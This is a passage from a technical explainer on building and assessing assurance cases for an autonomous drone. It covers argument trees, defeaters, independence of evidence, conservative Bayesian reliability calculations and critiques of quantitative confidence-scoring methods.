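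This reply justifies using records as evidence for claims that tests can't check, but not accepting a signed form in place of a test that the buyer could have run. It also depends on the records being true, so somebody has to check them. Powell and Oswald want the people who assess the card to be different from those who complete it, and warn that the result depends on the assessors' skill and diligence.

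Assessors can check a sample of records instead of every one. If 10 per cent of the records of image sources are false, assessors who trace 29 randomly chosen records back to the original source have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This works only if they can recognise a false record, so they need access to the original source and not just the supplier's summary.

The table lists common records and the mistakes that readers of a package are most likely to make about them.

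| Record | What it supports | What people wrongly take it to support |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a weapon | The weapon can be used lawfully under the stated conditions | Every attack with it will be lawful, or its error rate is low |
| Senior approval under Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials judged that the weapon met the directive's criteria | The weapon reached a fixed level of reliability |
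| Exemption from the senior review | Officials placed the intended use in an exempt category | The weapon is low-risk or needs less testing |
| Cybersecurity authorisation | An official accepted the known security risks of a particular system | The system has no weaknesses, or its model resists deceptive inputs |
| Responsible AI assessment | The team looked for certain risks and recorded its response | The response worked |
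| Operator training certificate | A named person completed training on a stated version | That person will catch the system's mistakes in combat |
| Supplier's system card | The supplier disclosed certain facts and test results | The product will perform equally well in the buyer's conditions |
| Data provenance record | The data came from the stated sources | The labels are correct, or the data match the defined use |
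| Contract warranty | The buyer has a legal remedy if a promise proves false | The promise is true |

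## The argument that connects the evidence to the claim

The drone's package might now contain a trial log, a hazard log, a proof for the monitor, configuration records and certificates. A risk owner could read all of them and still not know whether the claim about the drone is true, because they come from different offices and deal with different questions. The package also needs an argument for how, together, they support the claim.

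### How engineers draw an argument

Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. For each claim, the team writes a short argument for why the claims or evidence below justify it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main alternative, is similar but uses "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments, and "solutions" for evidence.

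Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report for Dstl, list five kinds of step that researchers identified by studying real safety cases:

| Step | What it does | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" becomes "fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 missions" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One claim becomes separate claims about the trial, the design and the crews |
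| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | A claim about drones in service becomes a claim about the drones in the trial |
| Calculation | Derives a claim mathematically | 2,995 missions without a dangerous failure support the claimed rate at 95 per cent confidence |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to a document | The trial log shows that the drones flew those missions |

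A step may also need a side claim, which is a condition that must hold for the step to work. For example, the substitution above works only if the drones in service are equivalent to those in the trial.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter kind of assurance case in which every step should be deductive: if the narrower claims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must be true. A team that cannot achieve this has to mark the gap, if necessary with a side claim that reads "something missing here", so that reviewers can see where the reasoning is incomplete.

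They also want teams to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Their example is a test report that a system "passed N tests". This is poor evidence of reliability, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The drone's log therefore has to show 2,995 missions in a row without a dangerous failure, and no other trial missions.

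### The drone's argument

A short version of the drone's tree might look like this:

- Top claim: within its defined use, the drone has fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 missions.
  - Test branch: the drones in the trial met this rate.
    - They flew 2,995 missions in a row without a recorded dangerous failure, and no others. Evidence: the trial log and the original test plan.
    - The range's radar records every dangerous failure. Evidence: a comparison with recorders on the drones.
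    - The missions resembled those that the unit will fly. Evidence: a comparison with the unit's flight plans.
  - Design branch: the drones in service are at least as safe as those in the trial.
    - They have the same software and parts. Evidence: configuration records.
    - The design controls hazards that the trial was unlikely to include. Evidence: the hazard log and the monitor's proof.
  - Compliance branch: crews and security in service are at least as good as in the trial.
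    - Operators have trained on this software version. Evidence: training certificates.
    - Intruders cannot easily replace the software or take over the control link. Evidence: the security authorisation and the assessors' findings.
  - Side claim: no other difference between the trial and service makes dangerous failures more likely.

Each document in the tree has a specific purpose. The trial used trained operators, so its failure rate applies only to units whose operators have similar training, and a training certificate is evidence that they do. The side claim is the hardest part to support because crews in the trial had slept and were not under fire, and the drones may have been new.

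### Complementary and alternative support

The three branches are complementary, meaning each covers part of the claim and the argument needs all of them. If the configuration records show that the drones in service have different software, perfect training certificates do not help.

Pieces of evidence give alternative support when each supports the same claim on its own. For example, the trial flights and the monitor's proof both support the narrower claim that the drone stays in its corridor. The proof would still hold if the planner happened to choose few bad routes during the trial, and the flights would still provide some evidence if the proof used the wrong braking figure.

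Treating branches that must all be true as alternatives can greatly overstate confidence. Suppose a reviewer has no doubts about the compliance branch or the side claim, but is 75 per cent confident in the test branch and 50 per cent confident in the design branch. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer's confidence in the top claim should be 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 per cent, because both branches have to be true. A reviewer who treated them as alternatives would think the claim failed only if both branches did, and would get 1 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5 per cent. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses the same two starting figures to illustrate alternative support.

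Their example of alternatives is a system that is "fit for use" because its tests were conclusive and because engineers formally verified it. Treating the drone's trial and the monitor's proof as alternatives would be a mistake, because the proof covers the corridor but not blocked landing spots. The proof could not support the top claim if the trial evidence failed. A reviewer can check for this mistake by crossing out one item and asking whether the other still supports the whole claim.

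*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) draws a similar distinction between subclaims that cover different circumstances and subclaims that address the same circumstance in diverse ways. Only diverse support can make the parent claim more credible than any of its subclaims. The diagram may look the same in both cases, so the team has to write down which kind of support the subclaims provide.

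### Evidence that shares a source

Alternative support is most valuable when the items of evidence could not all be wrong for the same reason. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright compare the informal case for using several lines of argument to the case for running several versions of a program, in the hope that one will work when another fails. The comparison also shows the danger, because programs that two teams write from the same faulty specification may fail together.

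Two items of evidence can share a source even when they come from different offices:

| Two items in the package | What they may share |
|---|---|
| The landing model's test score and a series of simulated landings | The same photographs of obstacles |
| The monitor's proof and a simulation of attempts to leave the corridor | The manufacturer's braking figure |
| A supplier's system card and a government report that quotes it | The supplier's own test |

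Suppose the monitor has a flaw, and two checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the manufacturer's braking figure is wrong in a way that makes both checks miss the flaw. Each still misses it 10 per cent of the time overall, but both miss it about 5.3 per cent of the time, so the second check is much less useful than it would be if the errors were unrelated.

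Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns that redundant components may share software, calibration or power. The remedy for evidence is to trace each item back to its origin and list the datasets, simulators, measurements and supplier statements it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby include independence among the conditions that should be stated in a side claim and defended there.

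Items of evidence are rarely completely independent, because everyone working on the drone probably has the same description of its mission. It is more practical to ask whether two items share the assumption most likely to be wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that combining alternative arguments increases confidence by reducing the set of assumptions that the case relies on. Another simulation using the manufacturer's braking figure would add little, whereas testers' own measurements of the drone's braking would not depend on that figure.

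### Dangers that fall between two reviews

Separate reviews can also leave part of a claim with no support. In the robot example from Kapusta and colleagues, the penetration testers and the safety board both approved the robot without examining manipulated inputs. The two approvals are complementary, though they might look like alternative support for the claim that the robot is safe. One covers familiar software weaknesses and the other covers mechanical reliability, and even together they do not cover the whole claim.

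The same gap could occur in the drone's tree. The security assessors might check whether an intruder can replace the software, while the safety engineers check whether the monitor can handle the planner's mistakes. Both groups might miss an attack in which an enemy paints a roof with a pattern that makes a blocked landing spot look clear, because the enemy never enters the software and no part breaks.

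Different vocabularies make such gaps harder to notice. Kapusta and colleagues point out that security specialists discuss threats and exploits, safety engineers discuss hazards and mishaps, and legal offices may use neither set of terms. Even "model" can mean different things. Writing the claim in plain words avoids some of this confusion. If the team writes "the drone lands safely when someone has altered what its camera sees", the team can ask each office what evidence it has.

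Kapusta and colleagues expect teams to reuse existing safety, security and ethics documents in the argument, which should save them from repeating tests. Reuse reveals the gap, but somebody still has to fill it by trying deceptive patterns on the drone. The tree helps only if the team investigates its side claim. If someone simply signs a statement that nothing else could go wrong, the painted roof will stay hidden, as it was in the separate reports.

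### Recording reasons the argument might be wrong

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, or reason to doubt an argument:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, one of the drones crashed at a demonstration last month.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the radar may lose track of drones near the ground, so the trial log could be missing some failures.
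- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. For example, the log is accurate, but all the flights took place in one month, so the result may not hold for the rest of the year.

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, which makes them slow to think of reasons to doubt the argument. Assurance 2.0 calls these reasons defeaters and makes searching for them part of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team build a "countercase" for the opposite claim. That team has an easier task, because one strong defeater is enough to make its case.

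Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what happens next, in work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA. Take the doubt about the radar:

1. A reviewer attaches the doubt to the claim that the radar records every dangerous failure. That claim becomes "unsupported", and so do the test branch and the top claim, even though the 2,995 flights have not changed.
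2. The team investigates by comparing the radar's records with those from the drones' own recorders.
3. If the radar missed nothing, the team has refuted the defeater. The claims regain their support, and the defeater stays in the file for anyone who later has the same doubt.
4. If the radar missed some failures, the team has to change the argument, the trial or the drone. It could, for example, improve the tracking near the ground and repeat the trial.
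5. If the problem is small enough, the team can instead accept it openly as a residual risk.

An unsupported claim may still be true. If an operator's training certificate has expired, for example, the drone may still be safe, but the case no longer shows that it is. The method applies this rule throughout the tree, so a false subclaim normally makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false.

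Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby allow a reviewer to start with a doubt as loose as "I think there's something missing here", but the team must then either dismiss it as unwarranted or turn it into a specific objection. This keeps people from blocking a case with a vague doubt. A large system could still attract hundreds of doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes ranking defeaters so that teams deal with the most significant first, though the case remains incomplete until they have refuted or accepted every one.

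The opposite problem, accepting every awkward doubt as minor, is probably more common under a deadline. If fifty independent doubts each have a 1 per cent chance of invalidating the claim, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Reviewers therefore need to consider accepted doubts together as well as one by one.

There is little direct evidence that this method leads to better decisions. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers and in research projects, but this is much weaker evidence than a comparison between programmes that used the method and programmes that did not. Writing down objections and answering them takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. The full method, with its special software and several levels of defeaters, needs a stronger justification.

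### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose that, according to the hazard log, the monitor keeps the drone in its corridor in light wind, but on the 1,400th mission of the trial a drone leaves the corridor in light wind and hits a tree. The team should not average the good hazard analysis with the bad flight and call the result acceptable, because the crash is direct evidence that the log is wrong. The log shows only that the analysts did not foresee the crash.

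After the crash, the test branch no longer supports the top claim. The claim could still be true, because a drone that meets it can easily fail a test that allows no failures.

The team now has to find the cause. Perhaps the brakes weaken when the battery is low, and the analysts overlooked this. Engineers could make the monitor intervene earlier, but this would create a new software version, and the team would need to justify which earlier flights still count as evidence. The team would also have to check the hazard log for other places where the analysts assumed full braking.

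The developers might instead blame the conditions. If the wind records show a gust of 9 metres per second, the mission was outside the drone's limits and does not count against the claim. But the team then has to apply the same rule to the successful missions, so if 200 of those also had strong gusts, they do not count towards the 2,995. Without this check, a team could exclude any failure by blaming the conditions while still counting successes in the same conditions.

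Sometimes a simulation conflicts with an expert's judgement. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a report by the Systems Engineering Research Center, works through such a case by calculating the value of a physical test. Suppose a simulator predicts almost no crashes in haze, but a sensor specialist thinks it models haze badly and expects one flight in ten to crash. If the specialist is right, 30 flights in haze have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one crash. If there are no crashes, the specialist's estimate becomes hard to believe. The flights are worth the expense only if the result could change the decision. If the unit will never fly in haze, it would be cheaper to exclude haze from the claim.

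### American guidance and the limits of arguments about AI

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends much of this approach to teams that choose to build an assurance case. It recommends CAE and, for machine-learning components, a process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The guidebook's example diagram comes from the British templates for Dstl. Teams should develop the case alongside the system, so that they can still change the design if they find a weak point in the argument. For example, if the drone's developers had drawn their tree before choosing a satellite receiver, they might have noticed that the planner and the monitor both depended on it.

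The guidebook also recommends "diverse evidence from various sources", but its advice on assurance cases doesn't explain how to check whether two sources are independent. A test report and a simulation could meet the recommendation even if both relied on the same faulty braking figure. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases for complex systems can become complicated and that overall confidence in them is hard to judge.

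AI adds further uncertainty at every level of the argument. The top claim may leave out something that matters, such as jamming. The theory behind a step may be immature, as it is for predicting how a neural network will behave between tested points. The origin of the evidence may be unclear, especially if a supplier will not disclose its training data. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, analyses the causes of uncertainty in such arguments and proposes extensions to conventional safety methods. It concludes only that these extensions, if combined, "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. An argument tree for the drone's neural network therefore deserves less confidence than an equally tidy one for its battery rule.

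## Calculating confidence from mixed evidence

The drone's argument tree shows a risk owner which claims have support, but not how much confidence that support justifies. The tree ends in a yes-or-no claim, and as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out, developers often cannot make such a claim without qualification. Several methods therefore attach a probability to the claim. For the drone, this means combining a count of flights with a proof, a hazard log and training certificates, which are much harder to turn into numbers.

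### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trial (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. A full prior is hard to justify from non-test evidence, because nobody can tell from a hazard log whether a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is more likely than 4 in 10,000.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a basic version in which the assessor gives a single figure, the probability that the system meets an "engineering goal" stricter than the claim.

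For the drone, let *b* be the limit in the claim, 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 missions, and let *e* be the engineering goal, 1 in 10,000. Before the trial, the assessor has confidence *t* that the drone meets the goal. The least favourable prior then has two parts:

- With probability *t*, the drone only just meets the goal and has a failure rate of exactly *e*. A better drone would be more likely to get through the trial, so a clean trial would count for more in its favour.
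- With probability 1 − *t*, the drone's failure rate is barely above *b*. It breaks the claim, but has the best chance of any such drone of getting through the trial undetected.

These two drones complete *n* missions without a dangerous failure with probabilities (1 − *e*)ⁿ and (1 − *b*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence in the claim after *n* such missions is at least

*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

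For this to reach 95 per cent, the first term in the denominator must be at least 19 times the second, which gives

*n* ≥ ln[19(1 − *t*)/*t*] / ln[(1 − *e*)/(1 − *b*)].

| Prior confidence *t* | Confidence after 1,000 clean missions | Clean missions needed for 95 per cent | Days at 20 missions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.7% | 830 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 90.8% | 1,731 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 3,270 | 164 |

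For 100,000 tests without a failure and *t* = 0.7, the formula gives 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3.7 in 100,000 if the goal is perfection, and below 4.7 in 100,000 if the goal is 1 in 100,000. Salako and Zhao report the same two figures.

The 3,270 missions in the last row exceed the 2,995 of the classical test, even though the assessor began with some favourable evidence. This is because the classical test limits how often a bad drone passes but ignores how often a good one does. A drone that fails on average once in 10,000 missions would complete 2,995 without a failure only 74 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for a drone at the limit. If the assessor thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise confidence to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes another 275 missions. The Bayesian trial is shorter than the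 classical one only if *t* is above about 0.56.

The number of missions needed also depends on the engineering goal. If the non-test evidence supported a goal of only 1 in 2,000, an assessor with *t* = 0.5 would need 5,885 missions, because good and bad drones would be harder to tell apart.

After a single dangerous failure, the least favourable assumption about a drone that meets the goal is that it is almost perfect, because an almost perfect drone would hardly ever have failed. The assessor therefore also has to justify a lower limit on the failure rate. If that limit is 1 in 100,000 and *t* = 0.9, a drone with one failure would need about 5,400 missions to reach 95 per cent confidence, instead of 830 with no failures.

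The worst case also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve for the probability that a system will work on its next *m* uses. If the drone has flown 830 clean missions and *t* = 0.9, the probability that it completes the next 600 without a dangerous failure is at least about 92 per cent. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is pessimistic for one question may not be pessimistic for another. The method also does not correct for an assessor's choice of too high a value of *t*.

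### Justifying the starting figure

Non-test evidence enters the calculation through the value of *t*. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, list formal analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and improvements in development methods as possible grounds for that value. In their example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than 1 use in 1,000, partly because its developers had to meet Safety Integrity Level 3, a grade in an international safety standard. Salako and Muhammad add successful use in other environments and the expertise of the development team.

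For the drone, the monitor's proof would be good grounds for raising *t*, provided that testers had measured the braking and drift themselves. Years of service by an earlier model with the same airframe and autopilot would also be good grounds. The hazard log would help less, and a legal review of an armed version would hardly help at all.

None of this can be used to calculate whether *t* should be 0.8 or 0.9. The best basis would be a track record. If 18 of the last 20 drones developed in the same way had met a goal of 1 in 10,000, an assessor could reasonably start at about 0.9. But showing that even one drone meets that goal at the usual confidence takes 29,956 missions without a failure, so few organisations could have such a record. In practice, *t* is an expert's judgement. Most experts could not defend choosing 0.9 over 0.8, yet that choice changes the number of missions required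 by 901.

At *t* = 0.95 the formula requires no missions, which gives a programme manager with a deadline a reason to favour a high value. The assessor should therefore choose *t* before the trial and record the reasons, and the package should show the result for several values, as in the table above. If the risk owner would make the same decision at 0.5 and at 0.9, the disagreement about *t* does not matter.

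The missions in the trial must also not influence *t*, or they will be counted twice. Suppose an assessor sets *t* at 0.5 before the trial, and the drone then flies 830 missions without a dangerous failure. Confidence rises to 68 per cent. If the assessor instead raised *t* to 0.9 because of those missions and then entered the same 830 missions in the formula, the result would be 95 per cent.

This mistake is easy to spot when one person makes it, but it can also happen indirectly. For example, engineers may tune a simulator with the first 400 trial flights, and a hazard analyst may then cite the simulator as a reason for confidence in the design. Developmental flights can contribute to *t* or, if they were representative, to *n*, but not to both.

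### When more successes lower confidence

Like the classical calculation, the formula assumes that missions are independent. Shared weather or an error that corrupts the software's memory could make this assumption false. Salako and Zhao let the assessor express this doubt as a prior probability, written here as *c*, that results are positively correlated, meaning that a failure on one mission makes a failure on the next more likely.

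The least favourable case is a drone that is barely over the limit and whose missions all succeed or all fail together. Such a drone would pass a trial of any length 99.9 per cent of the time. If *c* is no more than 1 − *t*, the assessor's confidence after *n* clean missions becomes

*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *t* − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ + *c*(1 − *b*)].

The last term does not shrink as the trial goes on, whereas the terms for independent missions do. With *t* = 0.9, the drone's results would be:

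| Doubt about independence *c* | Clean missions needed for 95 per cent | Highest confidence the trial can give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 1,008 | 98%, after about 4,400 missions |
| 0.05 | Never reached | 93%, after about 2,200 missions |
| 0.1 | Never reached | 90%, before the trial starts |

After the peak, every further success lowers confidence. Even a good drone has a small chance of failing on each mission, so a very long clean record is slightly less likely if the missions are independent than if they all go the same way. With *c* = 0.01, confidence falls back below 95 per cent after about 15,600 missions. In the last row, the doubt about independence is as large as the doubt about the drone, so the trial can only lower confidence.

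Some quite plausible faults in a trial have the same effect as the implausible case in which a drone's missions all succeed or all fail together for months. The range may be too easy, or the radar may not record crashes near the ground. Either fault would produce clean results however long the trial lasted. Salako and Zhao give both as pessimistic explanations that an assessor has to rule out with other evidence.

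In one example with 100,000 clean tests, a doubt of only 0.35 per cent about the trial raises the 99 per cent bound on the failure rate from 4.7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10. This result depends on an extreme assumption, and an assessor who can exclude that assumption need not accept the result. Even so, testers should spend some of their time checking the trial. For example, they could crash an old drone on purpose to see whether the radar records it, which might increase confidence more than another thousand flights.

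Surprisingly, a few failures can help. A recorded failure proves that the instruments can detect one, and a failure followed by a success proves that the missions do not all have the same outcome. Confidence can then approach 100 per cent, though only after many more missions. Confidence also stops falling if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system would never fail, however long the trial. An assessor might accept that possibility for the drone's monitor, which is small and has a proof, but not for its learned route planner.

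### Adding a proof to a trial

Non-test evidence can provide alternative support by forming a separate argument for the same claim instead of feeding into *t*. The British defence standard 00-55 suggested combining statistical testing with a proof that the software is correct. Littlewood and Wright studied this combination with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show direct dependencies between uncertain quantities.

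Littlewood and Wright's network has six variables: the system's true probability of failure, whether its specification is correct, whether the proof succeeds, whether the test oracle is correct, whether the tests show any failures, and whether the assessor accepts the system. They examined the best outcome, in which the proof succeeds and no test fails. They used twelve numbers to describe an expert's prior beliefs. They assumed pessimistically that any system can pass a proof against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

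Adding the successful proof to the tests cut the expert's doubt about the claim to a third under one plausible set of beliefs, but left the expert less confident than before under others. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drone projects have a wrong specification. The testers in those 100 projects use the same specification to decide what counts as a failure, so they never record one.

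1. After a long trial, 820 projects have a clean record. In 720 of them the specification is right and the drone meets its claim. The other 100 have the wrong specification, and 50 of their drones do not meet the claim. The doubt after the trial is 50 in 820, or 6 per cent.
2. Engineers then try to prove each drone's software correct. They succeed for only 216 of the 720 good drones, because software can meet the claim without being flawless. They succeed for all 100 drones with the wrong specification.
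3. Among the 316 projects with both a clean trial and a proof, 50 drones do not meet the claim. The doubt has risen to 16 per cent.

In this case, a successful proof lowers confidence because proofs succeed more often when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce this result. The practical lesson is to examine the specification separately and to have testers define failure without relying on it.

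### Scoring the whole argument

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with a single claim about a failure rate. Other methods give every item of evidence a score and combine the scores upward through the argument tree. The basic idea is to treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a preset threshold (Nešić, 2021).

The simplest way to combine scores is to multiply them, which is correct if the top claim depends on every subclaim and the doubts about them are unrelated. With 20 subclaims at 0.99 each, the product is 0.82. At 0.95 each, it is 0.36. A top-level score of 0.95 would require about 0.997 for every subclaim. Few reviewers could say whether they were 99.7 or 99.5 per cent sure that the radar works, yet that difference across all 20 subclaims would lower the result from 0.95 to 0.90.

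Doubts about a drone are seldom unrelated, so *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on a tool for assurance cases, recommends adding them. Twenty doubts of 1 per cent give a total doubt of at most 20 per cent, however they are related. Twenty doubts of 5 per cent add up to 100 per cent, so confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent, with the highest figure applying if all 20 doubts had one shared cause. The scores alone cannot narrow this range because they do not include information about how the doubts are related.

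Both rules also give more detailed arguments lower scores. If a team splits its 20 subclaims into 40 and again gives each 0.99, the product falls from 0.82 to 0.67, although the drone is the same. A team that carelessly leaves subclaims out can get a higher score.

#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent more than "all of these must be true". Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe a version by Hobbs and Lloyd. The assessor gives each item of evidence a probability, and for each step in the argument chooses:

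- whether the claim needs all the items below it or just one of them;
- a "leakage", which is the chance that the claim is false even if all the items it needs are true;
- a weight for each item, which sets how much the claim suffers if that item alone is false.

Suppose the drone's top claim has a test branch at 0.95 and a design branch at 0.90, with a leakage of 0.02. If the claim fails whenever either branch does, confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 84 per cent. If a false design branch only halves the belief in the claim, confidence is 88 per cent. The assessor has to choose how much a false branch reduces that belief, usually without data.

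#### Dempster-Shafer methods

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by leaving some belief uncommitted. Subjective logic, a related method, divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the version by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it give

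belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

If the monitor passes all eight checks, the belief is 0.80 and the uncertainty is 0.20. If it passes 80 checks and fails 20, the belief is nearly the same, at 0.78, but the disbelief is 0.20 and the uncertainty is only 0.02. The risk owner should order more checks in the first case and a redesign in the second.

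The rule for combining opinions depends on whether they are based on the same data. If two teams each made eight successful checks with different data, Herd and colleagues would use "cumulative fusion", which here adds the checks together, and belief rises to 0.89. If the teams used the same data, "averaging fusion" leaves belief at 0.80. This is a sensible way to avoid counting evidence twice, but someone still has to find out whether the data were the same.

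### Do the scores work?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), two NASA researchers examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used a weighted average. For each proposal, the researchers recorded the inventors' claims and the evidence given for them. They then tried to reproduce the inventors' example and to alter it so that the method gave an implausible answer.

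They found such counterexamples for nine of the 12 and could not test the other three. Two of those had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

One common fault was that strong evidence elsewhere could hide missing or contrary evidence. For example, if the drone's log lists 21 equally weighted hazards, and the team has fully dealt with 20 and done nothing about the last, the average is 95 per cent, even though the neglected hazard might be the one that kills somebody. Another fault was that results depended on how analysts happened to divide up the hazards.

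The inventors' own evidence was thin. Most offered an example with a plausible answer, and only two proposals came with any data from people:

- In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When they repeated an assessment, their answers typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the type of step. They differed from the method's answers by about as much. But the experimenters used the same students' answers to calibrate the method and to assess it.
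- In a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation of another method, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. This measures what the experts expected, not how accurate the method was.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. Their counterexamples show that a technique can go wrong, but not that it does worse than reviewers relying on judgement alone, who also make mistakes. Only controlled experiments or historical studies could settle that comparison. Some later methods are designed to avoid these counterexamples, which is an improvement but does not show that a high score predicts a safe system.

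Diemert and Weber cite earlier interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases, who said they gain confidence in them most commonly through peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The barriers they described included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and an unpopular method can still be accurate.

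Diemert and Weber tried to measure the extra work. They modelled an argument as a regular tree and based its size on six published arguments with between 261 and 503 parts. They then counted the decisions an assessor would have to make with three methods. One was their own, Certus, in which assessors describe their belief in words, on nine levels from "reject" to "certain". For an argument with about 350 parts, they estimated:

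| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

The average case assumes that software supplies sensible default settings for four out of five steps. The decision counts follow from the model, but the hours are guesses. Diemert and Weber say they relied on intuition in allowing five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision. Judgements about evidence account for 11 of the 14 hours for the Bayesian network. If each took an hour, which would not be excessive for a simulator's validation report, the total would be about 135 hours. Diemert also works for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases.

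Even 135 hours is little compared with a trial that lasts months. The stronger objection to scoring is that nobody has shown the scores are right.

### Numbers or structured judgement

One reason to use numbers is that people combine uncertain information badly without them. A reviewer who is "very confident" in each of 20 subclaims will probably feel very confident in the whole argument, and the product rule shows why that may be a mistake. Several of the inventors in Graydon and Holloway's survey made this argument. Numbers also expose disagreements. Two officials may both call the design evidence "good" and discover only when they write down *t* that one means 0.9 and the other 0.5. Unlike a verbal rating, a calculation can also show how much confidence another month of flying would add.

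A single confidence score can make a guess look like a measurement. It can also hide the reason for doubt. A score of 84 per cent might reflect mild uncertainty about everything or a serious flaw in the radar, and only the radar flaw has an obvious remedy.

Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. To check whether the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false, they discuss measures such as

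[P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | not claim)] / [P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | not claim)].

The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure shows how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true minus its probability if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. It is near 1 for strong supporting evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. A good drone has a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure, and a drone whose failure rate is at the limit has a 5 per cent chance, so 2,995 clean missions score 0.87. A certificate that 95 per cent of safe drones and 90 per cent of unsafe ones receive scores 0.03.

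In most cases, though, Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough, because the benefit comes from asking the question. Their example is a test oracle that engineers had validated on the previous version of a system. Asking whether the requirements have changed since then can show that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the validation did not test the oracle against any new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby still find it useful to try a range of numbers to see what would change the conclusion.

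The CLARISSA presentation similarly applies numbers only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. Assessors use the numbers to find weak points and consider residual risks, but not to make the overall decision.

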